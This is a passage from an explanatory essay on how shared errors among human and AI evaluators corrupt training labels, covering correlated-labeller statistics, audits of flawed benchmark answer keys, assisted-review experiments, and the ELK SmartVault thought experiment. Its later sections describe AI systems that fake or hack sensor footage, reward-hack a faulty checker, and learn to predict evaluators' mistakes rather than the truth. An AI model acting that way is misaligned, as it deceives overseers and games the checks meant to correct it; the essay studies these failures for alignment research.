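This corresponds to an accuracy of 74%. The estimate for the original labellers is still 90%, so the method has swapped the two accuracies. The labels are exactly what three good labellers and one mediocre one would produce. A panel of physicists in 1880 would similarly have rated a colleague who rejected the aether as less accurate than themselves.

Suppose a fifth labeller is added, with the newcomer's accuracy and with mistakes independent of everyone else's. The average product is then 0.64 within the original three labellers, 0.64 between the two newcomers, and 0.384 across the two groups. No single accuracy per labeller can produce that pattern, so an analyst can now tell that at least one group shares an error. The analyst cannot tell which group it is, because the labels are equally consistent with the newcomers being misled on a fifth of the items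 and with the originals being misled on a fifth. An analyst who sided with the larger group would choose wrongly.

If the analyst knew that the two newcomers had unrelated blind spots, applying the formula to them and one of the originals would give the correct 74% for that original. But the analyst can only learn this from how the newcomers learned the task or what evidence they saw.

Parisi and colleagues studied the same structure, calling a group of labellers who aim for a target other than the truth a cartel. They imagined deliberate manipulation, but the mathematics would be the same for honest people who had learned from the same misleading textbook. Their formula for two cartel members with balanced classes depends on how closely each follows the cartel's target, but not on the target's accuracy. They proposed weighting labellers by a summary of all the pairwise covariances. In simulations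 where a fifth of the labellers belonged to a cartel whose target was unrelated to the truth, this weighting still produced nearly perfect answers, while majority voting fell far short. Every method they tried failed once the cartel grew too large.

The size at which a cartel defeats the method depends on how consistently its members follow their target. In the balanced case, with a target unrelated to the truth, the method recovers the truth if the sum of a² over honest labellers exceeds the same sum over cartel members, where a cartel member's a measures how well that person follows the target. Sixty honest labellers who are right 70% of the time contribute 60 × 0.4² = 9.6. Sixteen cartel members who follow their target 90% of the time contribute 16 × 0.8² = 10.2, so the method would recover their target instead. This is worrying for difficult judgements, because people who reason independently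 may well disagree with each other, while people who apply the same wrong rule agree.

Later methods are meant to model such dependence. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* adapts an approach by Jaffe and colleagues, which puts a layer of groups between the truth and the labellers. Each group has a hidden opinion. These opinions are independent given the truth, and members depart from their group's opinion independently. The analyst estimates the number of groups and their membership from the covariances. The approach still assumes independence, but between groups instead of between individual labellers. If all the labellers belong to the same group, as in the example of three misled labellers, the pairwise figures look the same as if there were no groups.

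Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, calculated the error that results from leaving dependence between labellers out of the model. With m labellers and d dependent pairs that the model omits, the estimates have an error of order d/m, which collecting more unlabelled items does not remove. Their correction estimates each labeller's accuracy from many different triplets and takes the median, so that a few triplets containing dependent pairs do no harm. It requires the fraction of pairs that are dependent to approach zero as the number of labellers grows. This requirement fails when everyone shares a misconception, because every pair is then dependent. In the worked example, every triplet gives 0.8, so the median is also 0.8.

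Medical researchers face the same difficulty with diagnostic tests that have no perfect reference. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* names two common causes of dependence between tests: they may measure the same biological marker, and they may all miss mild cases. Similarly, human evaluators may rely on the same cue, and they may all miss subtle faults. When *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* simulated two highly dependent tests, a model that assumed independence failed to detect the dependence, and its estimates of the tests' accuracy were off by up to 20%. The paper's own method was off by no more than 8%, provided its starting values were well chosen.

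Researchers who allow for dependence between tests must choose how to model it. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different dependence models give substantially different estimates of accuracy and prevalence. With ten tests or fewer, it is typically very difficult to tell from the data which model is right. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, add that researchers may not know whether dependence exists at all, or whether it affects the sick, the healthy or both. *Detecting departures* recommends specifying the dependence in advance, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work. Researchers are still looking for models that work without that knowledge. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class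 Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested statistical settings that shrink the estimated links between tests when the true structure of those links is unknown.

Pairwise checks can also miss dependencies. Bowkis and colleagues, writing about research findings that share assumptions, point out that there can be dependencies between groups of findings even when no two findings are correlated.

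Other models give each item a difficulty, so that labellers can all do badly on the hard ones. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add this to the Dawid–Skene model, along with terms for how well an item separates good labellers from bad and how easily labellers can guess its label. They say the model infers "consensus categories", a more accurate name than "true labels" for what any of these methods can recover from labels alone.

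### Agreement between AI supervisors

Developers now apply similar reasoning to labels that AI models produce. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Expert labels would have been too expensive, so they collected labels from several weak supervisors. A language model judged each step under three different prompts. Other models tried to finish the reasoning from that step, which counted as good if they usually reached the right answer.

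The researchers then scored each label by how much the supervisors agreed on it and how much they agreed on the 20 most similar steps. Training only on steps that scored high on both used about 62% of the labels and performed almost as well as training on all of them. Agreement therefore seems useful for choosing which labels to keep.

Agreement doesn't necessarily expose a shared error. The three judgements came from one model, and the models that completed the reasoning belonged to the same family. A misconception common to that family would produce high agreement on a step and probably on similar steps too. Chan and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that their reliability score equals the probability that a label is correct, and that similar steps have the same true label. A misconception that affected a group of similar steps would violate the first assumption, but every measure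 of agreement would remain high.

The supervisors also knew the correct final answer to each question, which they would not know in a hard-to-supervise task. Outside information of this kind can show whether a shared belief is true.

### Trusted answers and outcomes

Checking labels against a small number of trusted answers would expose the misconception in the worked example. On 100 items drawn at random, labellers with 90% accuracy would get about 90 correct, compared with about 74 for labellers with 74% accuracy. Chance would typically shift those totals by only three or four. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) extended the Dawid–Skene model to use known labels in this way.

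Chen and colleagues found that known labels are worth more when labellers' errors are linked. If the model is correct, a labelled item is worth a constant number of unlabelled ones. If the model omits dependence, the relative value of labelled items rises with the number of dependent pairs and the amount of unlabelled data, because unlabelled data cannot remove the resulting bias. In a real labelling task with equal amounts of data, estimates from unlabelled items scored 64.8 on F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms. The median correction raised the score to 68.1, and known labels raised it to 71.8.

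But the trusted items must be representative. If the people who write the answer key can settle only the items that the misconception doesn't affect, the labellers will score 90% on the key and the method will appear to have passed its test. This is likely whenever the same lack of understanding causes the misconception and makes the affected items hard to settle.

Shared errors are even harder to find when a question has no accepted criterion, such as whether a research direction is promising. A hundred trusted answers would have to come from leading researchers, whose shared judgement is in doubt. Using evaluators with different blind spots helps somewhat more, because a disagreement between economists and engineers, for example, at least shows that the question is not settled. But the disagreement could as easily come from different values as from a mistake, and label data cannot distinguish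 between the two.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying substitute tasks for which the truth is known. One option is to have laypeople evaluate work that takes a specialist to judge. Another is to give an AI model research problems that scientists solved only after its training data ended. Researchers can then measure shared errors among the laypeople or in the model's conclusions. Nobody can yet check whether the error rate carries over to questions that no specialist can answer.

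Outcomes can reveal a shared error even if no one understood the intended behaviour beforehand, as experiments did with belief in the aether. But an outcome confirms only what it depends on. Chan and colleagues warn that rewarding correct final answers can also reward faulty reasoning that reached them by coincidence. Checking the answer may therefore leave a shared misconception about the steps uncorrected.

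When there is no clear criterion, somebody also has to decide what the outcome means. Bowkis and colleagues observe that repeated testing corrects errors well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They consider AI alignment research a particularly bad case, because an overly optimistic safety assessment might be exposed only when a dangerous system is released. Before release, researchers have only indirect evidence. Ten papers might each provide evidence that a model is safe while all relying on one theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that undermines all ten, an eleventh paper based on it cannot reduce that chance, even if it agrees closely with the others.

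## How often experts and assisted reviewers miss errors

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to test AI models, show how often experts make mistakes near the limit of their understanding. Specialists write the questions and official answers, other specialists usually vet them, and anyone who doubts an answer can check it. Auditors have recently checked the answers in four well-known benchmarks.

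### Errors in expert-written answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each, and in the hardest cases days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) than in the others (128 of 300).

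AI models helped to find these errors. Epoch AI reported in a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, and planned a thorough human review before releasing corrections. The June figure of 42% may be higher because people found further errors, or because it includes errors that were not fatal. If it includes non-fatal errors, it overstates how many official answers were wrong. But the figure covers the whole benchmark, so the choice of problems did not inflate it.

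Selection matters much more for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In each, a model must fix a real issue in an open-source Python project, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out unfair tests and unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems kept, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

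Most of these faults made the tests reject correct work. One test suite imports a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a sound fix that uses another name fails. Another suite tests for three repairs although the description asks for only one. A reviewer who compares the description with the official solution could easily overlook such a fault, because spotting it means imagining other solutions a competent programmer might write. The failed attempts by o3 probably made the faults easier to spot, since they provided examples of other solutions.

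Tests that reject correct work make problems harder to solve, so they will be overrepresented in a sample of problems that models often fail. The rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4%, which is what it would be if the other 362 problems were all sound. The sample is also unlikely to include tests so lax that wrong fixes pass, because models would have passed those tests consistently.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed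 each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Both counts leave out any broken task that the filter failed to flag, which makes the estimate too low. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so nobody knows how many sound tasks they would also have called broken. The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

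Models evidently pass many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be deserved, but others could be due to lax tests or memory. On the older benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the description did not, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

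The research organisation FutureHouse audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, using human review and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports FutureHouse's finding that published literature contradicted the answer, or showed it to be misleading, for about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The experts who vetted the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully, so part of this rate reflects haste rather than the limits of their understanding.

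For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several AI models attempted the question repeatedly, and internal experts weighed the results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for those that looked repairable, and 1,143 were revised. The remaining 689 are unresolved.

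This doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the official answers were wrong, because items with serious ambiguity did not pass unchanged either, some faults were matters of notation, and Zhai and colleagues left questions unresolved if their field had no firm way of verifying answers. On the corrected benchmark, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. They gained 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong, as would be expected if the models had been right and the old answers wrong. However, AI models had also helped to flag suspicious items and suggest corrections, which may explain some of the models' agreement with the new answers.

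| Benchmark | How auditors chose items | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Whole benchmark | 42% of problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks that a filter flagged | 27% to 34% of all 731 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Questions in these two fields | About 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all fields | Whole benchmark | 46% revised, 28% unresolved |

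The audits show that ordinary expert vetting, even by three people working independently, can leave faults in a large minority of difficult items. Their percentages don't measure how likely an expert is to misjudge a given answer, because an item can fail because of its wording, its official answer or its tests, and the auditors used different standards.

### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

Training on human feedback also depends on what people notice when they judge a model's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. To get code with known bugs, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review.

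Contractors and AI critics then wrote critiques of the altered code. The AI critics included ChatGPT itself and CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that the researchers had trained on human ratings of critiques. To score the critiques, contractors compared them four at a time without knowing their source, and recorded whether each one identified the inserted bug.

Both AI critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers had asked contractors to insert only bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but if anything it favoured the humans.

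McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to three causes, in descending order of importance: contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some bugs were hard to find. Haste seems an unlikely explanation for the missed bugs, because the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They also reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals.

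A second set of tests used bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own and that a contractor had already caught. These bugs are more natural than inserted ones, but they are easier to find and cannot be used to measure what people miss. The researchers came closer to measuring missed natural errors when they ran CriticGPT on a large sample of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

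CriticGPT's help explains only part of the difference between 24% and 6%. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which probably contained more errors to begin with. There was also no answer key, so some of the 24% may be good answers that people marked down because of a persuasive but false critique. Even so, the comparison suggests that a second opinion from a similar reviewer would have left many errors in the training data. A researcher who saw only the 6% figure could have taken the reviewers' agreement as a sign of quality.

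The AI critics, CriticGPT included, also invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than contractors did. When contractors edited a draft critique by CriticGPT, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and far more thorough than unaided human ones. The edited critiques had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than those people wrote alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports that raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones more than 60% of the time, but that contractors sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about bugs that did not exist.

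Some false alarms are hard to avoid, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms by rewarding CriticGPT for highlighting more or fewer passages, but did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They also assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. Testing this would have required training separate models on assisted and unassisted ratings, which they considered too expensive. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the labels.

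### Checking a model's answer by research

In the critic study, the AI pointed out possible faults. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined a more common situation, in which people see a model's answer and must decide whether to believe it. They began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

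The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for the half of the experiment that tested factual knowledge. Recchia and colleagues propose that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The other half, on long stories that participants had no time to finish reading, showed no such pattern, as would be expected if they had little knowledge of their own to use.

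Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 40%. A model answers 60% correctly, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer, the pair scores 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, which is better than either alone. The person contributed some facts the model lacked, but caught none of its errors on unfamiliar questions. If a later model scores 90% and knows everything the person knows, the person's oversight adds nothing and the pair also scores 90%.

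The number of messages can't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the reanalysis shows that a team can outperform its members even when no one can evaluate the model's arguments.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They wanted questions on which unaided participants would do little better than chance. In the first experiment, 192 people could talk to GPT-3.5 before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people with its help were right 69% of the time. A second group also read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

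The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside evidence. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants:

1. stated how likely they thought each option was;
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate;
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

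Half of the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every one would have done slightly better than either group's average.

Most worryingly, on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research. One participant found no information that disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. The research was of some use, since it raised confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones.

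People can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would turn up an objection to a fifth of wrong answers and to 2% of right ones. Finding no objection should raise confidence to about 79%, and finding one should lower it to about 23%. Average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, to about 68%, because the few large drops outweigh the many small rises. This average should fall whatever the exact numbers, provided people start from sensible estimates and weigh the evidence correctly.

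Since the participants' average confidence rose, they probably gave too much weight to searches that found nothing. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the online evidence on those 12 questions may also have been unusually misleading. Because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before researching, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from seeing the answer first.

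The research suggestions may have failed because non-experts could not tell which ones mattered. Specialists judged that every wrong answer had at least one suggestion likely to help, but that on average only 39% of the six suggestions per answer were. Of the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they judged 55% likely to help. The researchers also suspect that the suggestions led some people to work through a list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

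Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, with participants who were not specialists. Earlier studies found that a debate between two AI models helps human judges more than a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. But a real adviser is usually right, so deferring to it is a much harder strategy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public study in which a method of assisted review had done better than showing human judges the answer of a leading model that chose which side to argue.

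### What makes an error easy to overlook

Research on which features of an answer mislead reviewers is uneven. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also cites evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before reaching their own. The paper argues for redesigning oversight and reports no new measurements, but the work it cites for these effects is empirical.

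People also seem to judge work more favourably when it agrees with them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which endorsed users' views and actions more often than other people did. Similarly, contractors in the critic study typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

It is less clear whether length and confident wording make reviewers miss more errors. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to seem more comprehensive and to contain more false claims, but this does not show that length itself makes a reader less critical. Zhai and colleagues list unjustified certainty among the faults that can occur in a benchmark's reference solutions, along with reasoning that looks correct but contains a subtle error. Neither finding shows how many more errors a reader misses when the writer sounds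 sure. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the model's reputation may have mattered more than its tone. One participant who could not settle a legal question chose the AI's answer because AI is right "more often than not".

Fatigue is a plausible cause of missed errors when people supervise AI agents, which work in many steps and may repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Much of the evidence on how hard it is to stay engaged is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues also make the broader claim that long use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it. This claim is based on studies of older automation and early findings about AI, and is more conjectural for today's agents.

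They also report that experienced developers use shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. But the SWE-bench Pro audit found that some of the benchmark's tests let incomplete fixes through, so code that passes can still be incorrect.

A reviewer can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, which may still be counted as a correct verdict. To make this kind of failure measurable, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and specialist subjects including law, surgery and Lojban. The datasets contain more than 2,400 samples that experts marked as reliable. Some flawed solutions came from models that had made a mistake or had been told to introduce one, and experts wrote others. Experts also checked the solutions, and most of the datasets record where the error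 is or what it consists of.

A reviewer, human or AI, can be tested both on deciding whether a solution is flawed and on identifying the flaw. One part of the programming dataset contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its flaw, so a reviewer who checks only the verdict would approve all of them.

The datasets do not yet provide a general error rate for human reviewers. The researchers mainly tested AI models, whose performance varied widely. For the medical questions, the "expert baseline" is a human clinician's performance. For the science and mathematics questions, it is how often o3, after seeing the labelled correct and flawed versions, agreed with the solutions' writers about where the first error was.

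### When a model's help can be checked

AI models exposed errors in the benchmarks that experts had missed, but in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, AI assistance did not make people better judges. The tasks differed in how easily people could check the model's claims. Once someone points out that a test requires a function name missing from the instructions, an engineer can confirm this by reading both. A participant without legal training who reads a plausible argument about hearsay has no comparable way to check it, and may not recognise the relevant rule even after finding it.

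The order in which reviewers work probably matters too. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers formed their own judgement of each task before reading the automated analysis. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also gave a first estimate, but it was mostly a guess, and they did all their research after seeing the model's answer. The same model provided the answer and the research suggestions, so its misunderstandings could have affected both.

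Better models may make errors both easier and harder to find. OpenAI reports that faults in benchmarks have recently become easier to find because models can inspect tests and failed attempts more thoroughly. But in 2024 it observed that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for people to spot. The experiments with human reviewers cannot show which effect is now larger, because they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

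Even a thorough review by experts and AI models together can leave questions open. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 items in Humanity's Last Exam. The reasons included disagreement between experts and a need for unusual assumptions or outside references. They published these items with notes on why they were uncertain and what kind of specialist might be able to resolve them.

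## Why predicting the evaluator fits flawed labels better than doing the task

When reviewers miss an error, they approve it, and their approval can become training data. A model that had learned the intended task would disagree with every such approval, and training would treat each disagreement as the model's mistake. A model that had learned to predict its evaluators would agree with their mistaken approvals as well as their sound ones, so it would fit the data better. The argument that capable learners will tend to predict their evaluators has five premises:

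1. Labels record what evaluators judged, which may differ from what is true.
2. Some of those judgements are wrong.
3. The learner has information from which the wrong judgements are predictable.
4. The learner can represent whatever predicts them.
5. Training favours the model that fits the labels better.

If all five conditions hold, training favours a model that reproduces evaluators' mistakes, even when the model also represents the right answers. We can learn a good deal about the first four from theory. We need experiments, such as those in which strong models learn from weaker supervisors, to find out whether real training follows the fifth closely enough to matter.

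### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the problem as a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and of actuators, the moving parts that the system controls. People can watch the room through a camera, but many of the system's action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

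1. A model called the predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. Another model, trained on people's judgements of such footage, predicts how good the result will look to them.
3. A search tries many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well.

A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show a false picture can produce excellent footage. The robot hand that hovered in front of its object exploited the same weakness. But the SmartVault's predictor could not have predicted what a hacked camera would show unless its computation somehow reflected the hacking. The system therefore already contains the information that people lack. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report it.

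The natural first attempt is to add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People cannot reliably label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone can follow what happened. They hope its answers will stay correct when the plans become too hard to understand.

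Two different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which of those places contains them. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing only the footage and the action sequence. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in the SmartVault, the translator answers "No" when asked whether it is there, and the simulator answers "Yes".

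If every training label is correct, both reporters fit the labels equally well. Which one training produces then depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one kind of solution when several fit the data equally well. A single predictable mistake favours the simulator. Suppose evaluators answer "Yes" about a clip in which a glass copy sits on the pedestal. Training penalises the translator for correctly answering "No", but not the simulator, which predicts the evaluators' "Yes" from the same footage. Because the labels record people's judgements of footage, a model of those judgements predicts the labels most accurately.

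Inductive bias might favour the simulator even if the labels contained no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and explain those counts with a short list of objects. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A simulator needs only people's rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program and may also be faster.

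Early the next year, the Alignment Research Center, which produced this work, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the translator. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal among the 197 it received. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a simulator's answers would depend only on the footage. However, a simulator could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers among those a person would consider consistent with the footage. This counterexample and several others assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, so they show that a method could fail but not how often it would.

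### Reasoning about people and reasoning as they do

A 2015 essay by Christiano about systems that label videos distinguishes two ways a model can predict a person's answer. One system reasons about the human, treating the labeller as part of the world and predicting which label that person will give. The other reasons as a human does, connecting videos to descriptions in roughly the way a brain would. Both give the same labels to ordinary videos. But suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". The first system may answer "apple", because a labeller might take the money, while the second finds no apple in the video.

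Christiano expected that a search for simple programs would tend to find a system that reasons about humans, while a search for small circuits would tend to find one that reasons the way humans do. A plausible explanation is that a short program can describe a whole world with a person in it if the search doesn't penalise running time, but a small circuit can't do that much computation.

The SmartVault human simulator described above applies human reasoning to the evidence a human would have. It can therefore make an evaluator's mistakes without predicting how the evaluator would respond to a bribe. The table shows how three reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

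| Event | Direct translator | Reasons as the evaluator does | Reasons about the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| A hacked camera shows the diamond in place after a theft | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view and offers the evaluator money to say "Yes" | No | No | Yes, if the evaluator would accept |

Reasoning as a person does would protect against bribes and threats, but not against misleading evidence. It also wouldn't help when evaluators misunderstand the intended behaviour, because a model that understands it as they do would make the same mistake.

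### How many mistakes make a simulator worthwhile

A simulator of the evaluator fits flawed labels better, but modelling a person may make it more complicated. The minimum description length principle measures both fit and complexity in bits. It selects the model that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions so that they reproduce the labels exactly.

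Suppose evaluators have given 100,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 500 (0.5%) are wrong in a way that their habits fully explain. A direct translator predicts the other 99,500 correctly. It has to treat the 500 mistakes as noise, and recording where they fall costs

100,000 × [0.005 × log₂(1 / 0.005) + 0.995 × log₂(1 / 0.995)] ≈ 4,540 bits

This is about 9 bits for each mistake. An evaluation simulator predicts all 100,000 labels and needs no corrections, so its total is shorter if its description is less than 4,540 bits longer than the translator's.

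Plain text of 4,540 bits would be fewer than 600 characters long, which is too short to describe human reasoning from scratch. But the simulator's advantage grows with the data. At the same error rate, a million labels would make it about 45,400 bits, while the description of the evaluator would stay the same length. If modelling the evaluator adds 20,000 bits, the simulator starts to give the shorter total description at about 440,000 labels.

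A learner that already models people well also needs to add less to predict the evaluator, because it can reuse that model instead of building a new one. Christiano and colleagues note that the SmartVault's predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. Language models trained on a great deal of human writing are in a similar position. However, a learner that already represents the facts also needs to add less to implement the translator, and only the difference between the two additions matters.

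A learner can also fit the mistakes without modelling the evaluator. If all 500 mistakes involve glass copies, it could act as a translator with one exception, answering truthfully except when there is a glass copy on the pedestal, when it says "Yes". That exception might take far fewer bits than a model of a person, and would save the same 4,540 bits. The learner would repeat the mistakes in the training data but still answer truthfully about a new kind of deception. A general model of the evaluator takes fewer bits when there are many kinds of mistake with a common cause in how people reason, because one model can then replace a long list of exceptions. The trade-off is therefore a stronger reason to expect copied mistakes than to expect a full simulator.

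Copying the pattern of mistakes doesn't always produce wrong answers either. Suppose the 500 mistakes all fall among 2,500 dimly lit clips, on which evaluators are wrong one time in five. A model that has learned this pattern still needs about 1,800 bits to record which dim clips they mislabelled, so it saves about 2,740 bits. But its most probable answer for a dim clip is still correct, because evaluators label most dim clips correctly.

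The same arithmetic gives the number of mistakes at which an honest reporter stops being favoured. If the translator's description is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, the translator is favoured until there are about 86 predictable mistakes among 100,000 labels. With a million labels, it is favoured only until there are about 65, so the tolerable error rate falls from 0.086% to 0.0065%. Ten times as much data with the same error rate would therefore favour the simulator.

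This helps to explain why Christiano and colleagues see efficient learning as a partial defence. They reason that if a reporter needs only 10,000 labels, developers can tolerate any error rate significantly below one in 10,000, because the data would then probably contain no mistakes. They caution that the method used to speed up learning must not itself favour the simulator, which sharing machinery with the predictor might do. They also note that in the hardest cases the honest reporter is complicated, so it may need a lot of data anyway.

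Neural networks do not calculate description lengths as they train, so the figures cannot predict when a real model would switch. They do show which way training pushes a model and how that push changes with the amount of data.

### Objections to the premises

Developers can take some labels from a test suite or a sensor instead of a person, but those labels record the instrument's output, which can also be wrong. The models that learned to write "python" to pass a faulty checker had no human evaluator to predict. Christiano and colleagues approve of using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

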